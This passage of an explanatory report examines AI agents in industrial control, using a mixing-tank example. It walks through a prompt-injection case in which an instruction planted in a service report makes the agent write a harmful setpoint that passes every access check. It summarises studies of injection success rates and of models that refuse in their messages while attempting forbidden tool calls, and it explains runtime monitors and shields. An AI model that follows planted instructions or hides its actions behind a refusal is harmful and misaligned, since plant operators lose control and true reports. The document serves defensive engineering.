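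The vendor is a larger source of change. A plant that rents a model over the internet requests it by name, and the vendor decides which model runs under that name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with fairness audits, points out that an audit made before such a change no longer describes the model in use, and that nothing in the audit shows it is out of date. The same would be true of a plant's acceptance test.

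According to *AI Assurance* (2026), vendors also retire hosted model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, while a software library pinned today will work the same way years from now. Industrial controllers commonly stay in service much longer than 18 months. A plant can avoid both problems by downloading a model and running it on site, as Hofmann and colleagues did with their spray-coating machine, but it then cannot use models that vendors offer only as a service.

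### A fixed function without a list

Suppose a plant runs a downloaded model on its own computer at temperature zero, uses software that fixes the order of addition, and checks the hash of the weights every morning. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the output is then a deterministic function of its inputs, because the weights, the input, the decoding method, the random seed and the numerical environment are all fixed.

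Setting the temperature to zero, if done properly, therefore makes the model's replies repeatable. This is useful because an engineer can replay a fault and get the same bad command again. But the engineer still doesn't know how the model will reply to a prompt that nobody has tried.

Checking the language model's hash doesn't help engineers list its behaviour in advance. They obtained the 64-row table for the tank's PLC program by working through the program's three rules, not from its hash. Nobody has such a table for the language model.

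A complete list of a general-purpose model's responses to every possible prompt would be too long to write. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain. The number of possible replies grows with length in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens.

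One rule in the PLC's code can cover billions of sensor readings, so a large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make a controller's behaviour impossible to list. The language model has no such code to read, because its replies come from arithmetic on billions of weights. If some of those weights amount to a rule about the inlet valve, nobody knows how to find it and prove that it always holds.

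Even stating the requirement is difficult. For the PLC, "whenever the level is at 95%" refers to one number in memory. A general-purpose model may get the level from a sensor reading, an operator's remark that the tank is nearly full, or a photograph of a gauge. A model checker would need an exact definition of every input that means 95%, and no such definition exists.

The model's response also depends on everything else in its context, including its instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. The tank's PLC remembers only two bits, but the agents at the Korean dry-air plant work from a long written description, and if an engineer adds one more past incident to it, the input to every later decision changes. Outsiders may also plant instructions in an agent's context, an attack known as prompt injection.

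Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the result of each action is added to the context for the next round. An agent with 200 possible commands can choose among about 10¹¹⁵ sequences of 50 commands. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that such an agent in effect writes many programs as it runs, which leaves "no fixed program to analyze". This is a better reason than randomness to accept the second premise, because it would hold even if the model always gave the same reply to the same input.

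The claim that a model's behaviour cannot be listed in advance applies to general-purpose use and present methods, not to every use of a neural network. A plant could make it false by narrowing the input. Suppose fixed code writes every prompt from one template with two blanks, the level in whole percent and the temperature in whole degrees, each from 0 to 100, and clears the context after each reply. There are then 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible prompts. At one reply a second, engineers could run them all in under three hours, check every command, and have a complete list of the model's behaviour in that role. But the plant could then copy that list into the PLC and disconnect the model, much as it could if a model had written code that engineers then froze. The template also removes the model's ability to read a maintenance note or respond to something unusual, which is the main reason to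 use a general-purpose model. Adding even a little history would make a complete list impractical again, because a template with the last ten pairs of readings would allow about 10⁴⁰ prompts.

### Bounding the error instead

Control theory offers a way to do without a list, which is to bound the model's mistakes. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed language models in control systems and set out how this would work. The model acts as a slow supervisor and supplies a parameter θ, such as a setpoint, to a fast conventional controller. They write

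θ = θ\* + δ

where θ\* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error, and they assume that large errors are rare:

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

For each error size ε, the function β gives an upper limit on the probability of a larger error. The tank's simple heater rule adds 4% of full power per degree of shortfall, so a setpoint error of δ degrees changes the heater's power by at most 4|δ| percentage points, which is 40 points for a 10-degree error. If the conventional loop tolerates disturbances well, the tank's temperature then stays in a band around its target. The band widens with the error bound and with the time between the model's decisions.

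The reasoning from δ to the temperature is standard control theory. The weak point is β, a bound that Du and Chan assume exists. They call their result "a design template, not a theorem". Nothing in a language model's construction supplies a value for β. A plant could estimate it from tests, but the estimate would apply only to inputs like those tested, which might not include an unusual maintenance note. Du and Chan name the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The conventional guarantees might one day carry over in a weaker, statistical form, but for now there is no reliable value for β.

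### Agents with a short list of tools

An engineer might answer that we only need to list the model's commands, not its replies. If the tank's agent has only four tools, which open the valve, close it, turn the heater on and turn it off, then no prompt can make it do anything else.

This is correct for single commands, and it is useful because such an agent cannot rewrite the PLC's program or start a cleaning cycle. A setpoint tool that accepts any 16-bit number would add 65,536 commands, which is still a manageable list.

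The 64 rows, however, also gave the conditions under which the PLC would operate the valve and the heater, which a list of tools leaves out. Opening the valve is harmless when the tank is at 40% but may overfill it at 94%, so a check on the command must also consider the machine state. The order and timing of commands can matter too. A run of 50 calls, each to one of four tools, has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. An agent may wear out the heater's contacts by switching it on and off every few seconds, even though every command is on the list and the temperature stays far from its limit.

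*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when they have only a few tools to choose from. Six models had ten simulated office tools, for jobs such as looking up contacts and booking meetings, and each tool always returned the same result for the same input. Each model attempted 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. Ten attempts at a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when requests were vague.

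These results partly support the engineer. Variation in the tool arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan puts this down to differences that hardly matter, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. But the argument of a setpoint command is a temperature, so the difference between 60 and 92 matters. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks were office work, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would run a tank. They do show that an agent limited to ten fixed tools can still behave in many different ways.

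### Learned controllers with few inputs

Another objection is that reinforcement-learning controllers already run part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, and nobody can read a rule out of their weights either. If an unreadable controller is unacceptable, it seems Aramco should switch them off.

Unreadable weights matter much less when a controller has few inputs. A learned controller for the tank would take two 16-bit readings. If a computer can evaluate a small network a million times a second, it can work through all 4.3 billion combinations in about 72 minutes. The engineers would then have a complete table of the controller's outputs without interpreting its weights. Those outputs are also bounded, so the hazard analysis team can start from the worst combination of valve position and heater power.

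This reply gets weaker as the controller grows. Thirty sensors would give 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to try. A plant with a controller of that size has to rely more on simulation, gradual introduction and separate safety functions, all of which Yokogawa used at Fadhili. The difference between a large learned controller and a language model is therefore partly one of degree.

The remaining reason is the model's breadth. A controller trained on one unit is useless on another, but Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported a finding by the consultancy Booz Allen that AI models could operate industrial equipment unfamiliar to them. An engineer listing what a narrow controller might do can leave out anything it was never connected to or trained on, but for a general-purpose model the engineer can leave out only what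 it is not connected to.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA with Australian and other partner agencies, also treats language models differently from predictive ones. It warns that both predictive and deep-learning systems are often opaque, as language models are, but it uses language models as its example of AI that "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its reasons are that they are unreliable and invent answers, and it does not mention the number of possible inputs. Those reasons support a similar conclusion but could weaken as models become more reliable, while the argument that there are too many possible inputs to list would still hold.

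### The comparison with human operators

Operators were never enumerable either, so the argument seems to count equally against everyone who has ever worked a night shift.

One objection is that this argument also applies to human operators, and in a sense it does. Plants manage people by means other than listing their behaviour in advance, and the objection succeeds to the extent that those means also work on models. Interlocks do, but training and supervision depend on facts about people that may not be true of models.

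The comparison sometimes favours the model. Vyas and Mercangöz note that operators under stress often rely on memory and informal rules of thumb instead of the official procedure. Operators have little practice with rare faults and must face them under time pressure, often amid a flood of alarms. A model doesn't get tired, and engineers can give it the full procedure every time.

The simplest difference between an agent and a human operator is speed. An operator who made 30 setpoint changes in an eight-hour shift and got one in 1,000 wrong would make a mistake about once every 33 shifts. An agent with the same error rate that made a change every ten seconds would make nearly three mistakes per shift. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A plant can largely deal with this by using fixed code to limit how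 often the agent may act. The interlocks will also still act before the agent, because a language model takes seconds to respond and a PLC scan takes milliseconds.

Accountability is harder to transfer to a model. An operator can lose a job or a licence, and may be standing next to the tank when it overflows. None of this applies to a model, and CISA's guidance leaves humans responsible for functional safety in any case. CISA (2026) listed accountability gaps among the risks when it announced further joint guidance on AI agents in May. Investigating a failure may be easier with a model. If the plant has logged every input and frozen the software, engineers can replay the decision exactly, or change one sentence of the context and see whether the command changes. They can't do this with a person, whose account of the failure may be incomplete or self-serving. But a replay only helps after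 a failure, so it can't replace the fear of consequences that makes an operator careful beforehand.

Copies of a model share their faults. Suppose two operators each have a 10% chance of missing a faulty level reading. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of one model with the same error rate and the same blind spot may both miss it nearly 10% of the time. Operators aren't fully independent either, since they learn from the same manuals and from each other. Engineers already know this problem from identical PLCs, which fail together when they run the same program. A rented model can affect more plants, because plants with no other connection may depend on the same vendor. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions a routing error at a model provider that affected up to 16% of requests. One benefit of sharing a model is that a correction reaches every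 plant that uses it, whereas operators are retrained one control room at a time.

The comparison with operators is weakest on openness to manipulation. A confident caller claiming to be from head office might talk an operator into raising a setpoint, but an operator can usually tell an order from the shift supervisor apart from a sentence in a supplier's document. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, current agents have no dependable way to establish where an instruction came from, and they are useful partly because they follow new instructions they find along the way. They also point out that a check that works 99% of the time gives little protection against someone who is looking for the other 1%. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for those failures in private, as often as necessary and without alerting anyone at the plant. An attacker can't practise on a human operator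 this way, and a message that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others.

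## Authorised commands that follow someone else's instructions

An attacker who plants an instruction in a model's input doesn't need to steal a password or break into the PLC, because the model already has permission to send commands. Access control is meant to stop people who lack that permission, so it doesn't block an authorised command that the attacker chose.

An access rule has three terms: who is asking, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to. On the mixing tank, one rule might be

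allow(agent, write, temperature setpoint) = yes

Before accepting a command, the PLC or a gateway in front of it confirms that the sender is the agent, usually by checking a cryptographic key that only the agent's computer holds, and then checks whether the agent may send that command. Network zones more coarsely limit which computers can connect to the PLC. These controls establish who sent a command and whether that sender may send it, but not whose intention it carries out. With fixed code this hardly matters, because the engineers settled the program's purpose when they wrote it. A general-purpose model takes its purpose from the text in its context, and other people may have written some of that text.

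### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program misled into using its legitimate authority for another party. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler broke no access rule, because it was allowed to write to that directory.

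Programmers can fix that compiler by making it open the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own. The fix works because the file name arrives separately, so the compiler can identify which part of the job came from the user. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions, the operator's request and the text of any document as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and is therefore an "inherently confusable deputy".

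The comparison in the title is with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the contents as commands. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or mark documents as data, but David C expects these methods only to make attacks less likely. This judgement is about how current models work and leaves open whether a future design could do better.

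### One instruction in a maintenance document

Suppose the tank's current product needs 60 °C. The agent is allowed to read documents and write any temperature setpoint from 20 to 88 °C, because other products run hotter. A contractor sends a service report on the heater, and somebody has inserted an instruction to raise the setpoint to 88 °C.

The operator asks the agent to check the report for unfinished work and prepare the tank for the next batch. A tool fetches the report and adds its text to the model's context, alongside the operator's request. The model treats the added instruction as part of the job and outputs a call to write 88. Ordinary code then connects to the PLC with the agent's key and sends the value.

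| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Application allowlist | Hashes of the agent's program and model file | Passes, because nobody has changed either file and the report is not a program |
| Authentication | The key used for the connection | Passes, because it is the agent's own key |
| Permissions | Whether the agent may write this setpoint | Passes |
| Firewall | Sender, receiver and protocol | Passes, because the plant opened this path for the agent |
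| Learned traffic pattern | Message type and address | Passes, because a write of 88 looks like a write of 60 |
| Range check | The value against 20–88 °C | Passes |
| Interlock and SIS | The tank's temperature against 90 °C | Neither acts |

Every check works as designed and the batch is ruined, but the tank doesn't overheat. If the instruction had asked for 92 °C, the range check would have rejected it, and without a range check the interlock would have switched the heater off at 90 °C. The attack can therefore do only what a badly mistaken operator could do within the same limits. In a larger plant, that might still include choosing settings that are harmless separately but harmful in combination.

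The log will correctly record that the agent wrote 88, which may mislead whoever reads it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six agencies, describes a similar problem in an office. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

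### How often models act on planted text

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested whether planted text changes what models produce from industrial documents. Five models turned source documents into structured records, for example by extracting product data from a datasheet or writing a work order from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers placed text in the source document or at the end of the prompt, intended to override the task or make the model omit information, change facts, break the required format or leak confidential details. A program searched each output for signs that the planted text had worked.

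The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). They worked 73.2% of the time when the text was at the end of the prompt and 57.0% when it was inside the document, which is closer to the case of the tank.

Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, but 55.8% on GPT-4o and only 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model. Attacks that changed facts were much harder to resist. They worked in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet and every trial on GPT-4o, and their success rate averaged 97% across the models when the task was to write maintenance work orders. A clerk who found a correction in a datasheet might well apply it too, so this result partly reflects how hard it is to judge a document's accuracy from that document alone. Watson and colleagues suggest checking facts against several sources. They used synthetic documents and measured what the models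 wrote, so their figures don't show how often a model would send a harmful command.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured which actions agents chose when managing computer networks. Each agent received a task and a document, such as a trouble ticket or a log, and chose one of six simulated tools. The most dangerous tool changed a device's configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios used blunt instructions to ignore policy, and the other half used plausible false claims, such as that a manager had given approval. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each ran all 80 scenarios, giving 240 runs for each form of protection. One form had two invalid outputs, which left 238 valid runs.

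| Protection | Runs ending in an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| The same instructions, with a reminder after the document | 21.7% |
| Document marked as untrusted data | 18.3% |
| Second call to the same model to judge the command | 10.0% |
| Configuration changes blocked altogether | 5.0% |
| Command checked against approval records | 0% |

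Without protection, the blunt instructions worked 67.5% of the time and the false claims 97.5%. Marking the document as untrusted reduced unsafe actions to about 1% for Llama 3.1 but only to 49% for Qwen2.5, so a prompt that protects one model may not protect another. These models are much weaker than those a plant could use in late 2026, so the 82.5% figure is a poor guide to current models.

The check against approval records allowed all 30 runs in which the change was approved and correct, whereas blocking every configuration change stopped all 30. The check compares the device, the change and the time with a record that the attacker cannot edit. With no failures in 240 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, calculated as z²/(n + z²) with n = 240 and z = 1.96. That figure adds little here, because no attack had a matching record and so the check was certain to refuse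 them all. An attacker who could alter the records would defeat the check. The test covered only the agent's first action, not text that an agent fetches with one tool and that affects a later command, as the service report did on the tank.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

An operator supervising an agent mostly sees its messages, so a message declining a suspicious request would be reassuring. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether such a refusal means that the model did nothing. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, medicines and IT infrastructure, and asked for actions that the rules of each field forbade. Many requests used known tricks for getting round a model's safety training. A run counted as a gap if

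the final message refuses AND it reveals no personal data AND the model attempted a forbidden tool call

In about 4,500 of the runs, the prompt included an instruction to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool. Even so, 219 of these runs (about 5%) were gaps, and every model had some. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

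Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after all the tool calls had ended. Some models may therefore have looked up confidential records and then declined to pass them on, which protects the data to some extent. If a model controlling the tank did the same, the setpoint would already have changed by the time it refused. The study shows that a refusal is unreliable evidence that a model took no action, but it doesn't measure prompt injection, because the requests came from the user and not from a planted document.

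The researchers also tried blocking forbidden calls and returning a denial. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the study could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation, but it still asked for four production credentials because the tools had their own access controls. The controls did block the attempt. Relying on access controls would fail on the tank, because the access rule permits the agent to write the setpoint.

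### What IEC 62443 covers

Some control engineers would answer that good network practice already deals with AI. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, as saying that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". Reynolds bases this on the standards' use of zones and of controlled connections between them, called conduits. A conduit carries only traffic that the plant has explicitly allowed, so an AI feature cannot communicate outside its zone without permission.

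This covers a model built into a SCADA product that would otherwise send plant data to its vendor or take instructions from the internet. Most AI in control rooms only advises, so the claim is reasonable for much of what plants now use. Zones also limit which documents an agent can receive and which PLCs it can connect to. The standards also require other controls, such as validating inputs that affect process control, which would stop a setpoint of 92 °C on the tank.

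The claim doesn't cover a model that the plant permits to issue commands. The firewall lets the write of 88 °C through because the plant opened that conduit for the agent. The instruction came in through another permitted route, in a report that the operator wanted the agent to read. Blocking outward connections works well against data theft, because a thief has to get the data out, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants the tank at 88 °C and needs no data back.

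In the same article, Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommends isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and having a person approve the changes they propose. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation points out that unexpected changes to process variables can indicate compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts.

### One-way links, identities and privileges

One-way data transfer gives the firmest protection because it doesn't depend on the model. If the agent is on the business side of a unidirectional gateway, a planted instruction can corrupt its report but cannot reach the PLC. It can then affect the process only if someone reads the report and enters the wrong setpoint. If the plant moves the agent to the control side so that it can change setpoints, the gateway stops documents arriving over the network, but people can still carry them in, for example on USB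 drives. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) calls removable media a significant route of attack on isolated systems.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that every agent have its own keys and that the system refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. An intruder then can't pose as an agent without stealing its key, and the plant can shut out one agent without affecting the others. Separate keys would not stop the command in the tank example, because the agent used its own key. They would help investigators see that the agent, not the operator, changed the setpoint. To find out why, investigators would also need the text in the agent's context. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output.

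Least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires, limits the damage a planted instruction can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. If the agent may write setpoints from 20 to 88 °C, the attacker can choose any value in that range. If the plant narrows the range to 55–65 °C for the current product, the worst result is an error of five degrees. Plants can also set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. CISA recommends granting privileged access only when needed and for a limited time. These measures are worth having, but they don't make the agent less likely to follow a planted instruction.

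A stricter version changes the agent's privileges according to what the agent reads. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. Contractors can't change the tank's setpoint, so an agent that had read the contractor's report couldn't either. The plant would lose some of the benefit of having one agent both read reports and adjust the tank.

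*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies a similar rule to each piece of data. The model writes a complete plan before it sees any tool results. Fixed code labels the data in the plan by how far the system trusts its source, and rejects any plan in which untrusted data would determine a sensitive action. This also stops false numbers, such as a wrong temperature in a datasheet, which a search for planted instructions would miss. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, the tested attack never succeeded. But enforcing the labels reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside data. Operators, for example, often want to use a setpoint from a supplier's datasheet.

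### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network and keeps checking each user and device instead of trusting them based on location. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published guidance on using it in OT. They note that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so many plants can't yet be sure who sent a command. Zero trust would be a real improvement for those plants.

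In October the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own guidance, mainly for defence systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the guidance calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications, and that the agency acknowledges old equipment may not support the necessary controls. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also warned that AI in OT creates new attack surfaces.

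Checking identity more often doesn't help against a confused deputy, because the agent's key is valid at every check. Verifying the workflow could help. For example, a plant might require every setpoint change to match a work order that the agent cannot edit, much like the approval records in the network tests. CISA also describes detection based on a written specification of valid behaviour. If the specification gave 55–65 °C for the current product, a setpoint of 88 °C would set off an alarm. Somebody has to write and maintain these records for each product. The April guidance doesn't mention AI, which the NSA (2025) and its partners covered in separate guidance the previous December.

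In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further than any of these controls, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Permission to change a setpoint between 55 and 65 °C might be low-risk on a tank of warm water, but probably not on a chemical reactor.

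## Runtime monitors that do not rely on the controller

The tank's interlock switches the heater off at 90 °C no matter who chose the setpoint. A runtime monitor generalizes this idea: it is a trusted component that watches the running plant and overrides the controller before the plant leaves the safe set, the states from which it can still stay within its limits. Engineers then have to list what the monitor does instead of everything the controller might do, and a monitor can be small enough for that. The general-purpose model is still as hard to predict, but the plant's safety no longer depends on predicting it.

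### Protection without software

The simplest monitors, such as the relief valve on a pressure vessel, contain no software. A spring in the valve holds a disc against an opening. When the pressure multiplied by the disc's area exceeds the spring's force, the disc lifts and lets fluid out. A disc of 5 cm² with a spring force of 500 newtons lifts at 10 bar. No message can change this threshold, because the valve responds only to pressure.

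The mixing tank could have an overflow pipe at 95%, which works if it can drain liquid as fast as the inlet valve supplies it. The plant could also replace the electric heater with a coil carrying water at 88 °C. The coil can't heat the tank above the water's temperature, so no heater command could take the tank past 88 °C. Someone would have to alter or damage the equipment to defeat these limits. But they are inflexible, because a tank with this coil could never make a product that needs 89 °C. The coil also doesn't protect against heat from a reaction in the tank.

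The SIS is more adjustable. For the heater, its logic can be a single rule that cuts the power through a relay when the temperature reaches a trip limit. The rule has one input and one output, so engineers can check its response to every reading.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only what a program has done so far and can only stop the program. Such a rule has to be a safety property, which means that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, P is a safety property if the following holds for every execution σ, where an execution is a sequence of steps:

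if σ breaks P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ also breaks P

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. For example, "the tank never goes above 90 °C" is a safety property, because cooling the tank later doesn't change the fact that it reached 91 °C.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every batch eventually reaches its setpoint". A monitor can never detect a violation of this rule, because a tank that is still cold after a week might warm up tomorrow. Schneider's treatment of computer resources suggests adding a deadline, which turns "no user waits forever" into a safety property, "no user waits longer than a set time". For the tank, a monitor could check whether each batch reaches its setpoint within two hours.

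A monitor can check this rule more easily than it can enforce it. It can prevent a program's next step by stopping the program, but cutting the heater's power after 119 minutes won't bring the batch to its setpoint. Schneider notes that there are safety properties no monitor can enforce, and Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory to overcome several of its limitations. In a plant, a monitor can block commands, but it can only observe the time and temperature.

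Some rules can only be checked by comparing different possible runs. Suppose a plant wants to stop outsiders from working out a secret recipe from the tank's power consumption. Whether outsiders can do this depends on what the consumption would have been under other recipes, so a record of one run is not enough to check the rule. Schneider concludes that monitors cannot enforce such a rule exactly, although they can enforce a stricter one, such as keeping power consumption constant.

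Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, considered monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither. For example, a rule might require that every opening of a valve is eventually followed by a closing. In software, a monitor could enforce this by holding back the "open" command until the program also issued "close", then releasing both. On a real tank this would be useless, because the valve would open and shut at once. It would make more sense for a plant's monitor to shut the valve itself after ten minutes, which turns the rule into a deadline.

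Ligatti and colleagues also use two tests that apply well to plants. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves alone behaviour that already obeyed the rule. Permanently unplugging a heater to prevent overheating is sound but not transparent, because it also prevents safe heating. Much of the research on monitors for physical systems is about regaining transparency without losing soundness.

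### Acting before the limit

The examples so far have assumed that the tank stops warming as soon as the heater switches off. In reality, a heating element is hotter than the liquid around it and goes on giving off heat. Suppose that after running at full power it warms the tank by another 6 °C. An interlock that switches the heater off at 90 °C would then let the tank reach 96 °C. The monitor has to trip by

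90 − 6 = 84 °C

Measurement error and delay lower the trip limit further. If the thermometer may read 1 °C low, the tank warms by 2 °C a minute, and the sensor and relay together take 15 seconds to respond, the limit falls to 84 − 1 − 0.5 = 82.5 °C.

A fixed trip at 84 °C would also stop the plant from making its hotter products, some of which need 88 °C. But the element stores less heat when it has been running gently. Suppose the stored heat is proportional to power, so that it is worth 6 °C at full power and 2 °C at a third of full power. If T is the tank's temperature and R is the rise still to come from stored heat, the safe set consists of the states where

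T + R ≤ 90

The tank can then be at 88 °C with the heater at a third of its power, but not at 85 °C with the heater at full power. A monitor that accounts for R is more transparent than one that reads only the thermometer, but it needs a model of how the heating element stores heat, and that model may be wrong.

### Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (2001) lets a plant use a controller that nobody can verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts. An advanced controller (on the tank, the agent) normally runs the plant. A simpler fallback controller, which engineers have proved safe, stands by. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the fallback if leaving the advanced controller in charge could soon lead to a safety violation.

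Engineers have to work out in advance which states the fallback can recover from. If the module only checked whether the next state was within the limits, it might switch too late, as with the hot element. For a plant with linear equations and linear limits, engineers can compute both the fallback and the switching rule by a standard method. Mehmood and colleagues write that no direct method exists for other plants, and that this has limited the use of Simplex.

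Their own version, Black-Box Simplex, removes the need to prove the fallback safe. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands meant to leave the plant somewhere safe.
3. The decision module runs the plan through a model of the plant. If the plant would stay within its limits throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan. Otherwise it keeps the plan it already had.
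4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.

Suppose the module on the tank checks once a minute, and the fallback always adds "heater off". The tank is at 81 °C after running at full power, and the agent requests another minute at full power. That would heat the tank to 83 °C, and the stored heat would then take it to 89 °C, so the module accepts. A minute later the agent makes the same request. The tank would now peak at 91 °C, so the module rejects the request and runs what remains of the plan it stored a minute ago. The only command left is "heater off", and the tank peaks at 89 °C.

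The decision module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so every command it sends belongs to a safe plan. This proof of safety does not depend on either controller. If both produce nonsense or nothing, the plant follows the last safe plan. The proof requires a safe initial plan and a module that never accepts an unsafe one, and the module needs an accurate model of the plant to reject unsafe plans.

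Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle without colliding. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. When a decision module was added and set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, they stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone and the full design were both safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and the full design at least 1,600, so the full design interfered less with the intended routes. The module planned with the same model used to simulate the aircraft, so these tests support the logic of the design but can't show what happens when the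 model is wrong.

Designers of industrial AI have taken up the idea. Myklebust and colleagues reproduce a layout from an ISO/IEC technical report in which one component compares an AI function's outputs with a safe domain and can switch to a backup with limited functions. This supervising component can be a human, ordinary software or another AI. Using a general-purpose model here would defeat the purpose, because the plant would again depend on a component whose possible behaviours nobody can list. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) cite Simplex as a precedent for treating an industrial language model as untrusted. They add that their framework does not have the guarantees of a runtime monitor, because it evaluates the model's proposals offline.

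### Shielding

A shield is a monitor whose permitted actions are computed before the plant starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for learned controllers. One of its examples, a 100-litre hot-water tank, closely resembles the mixing tank. The inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must not overflow or run dry.

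The software treats this as a game. In every round, the environment picks any change in level that the description allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if the tank overflows or runs dry, or if the valve moves too soon. The software finds all the states from which the controller can avoid losing in every future round, whatever changes the environment picks. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of these states. The game for this tank has 602 states.

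The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and opens it when the level gets too low. The upper threshold is 93 litres because the valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres per second, or 6 litres in total, while nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the tank would reach 99, and starting from 94 it would be full. If the mixing tank had the same valve and capacity, its 95% limit would lower the threshold to 89%.

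A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works with a controller that nobody can retrain or that doesn't know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields forbid an action only if some environment that fits the description used to build the shield could then cause a safety violation.

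The description has to cover the worst that the real tank can do. If the supply pressure rises and the valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres may add 9 litres and overflow the tank. In the game, any behaviour outside the description counts as a win for the controller, so the software doesn't account for it.

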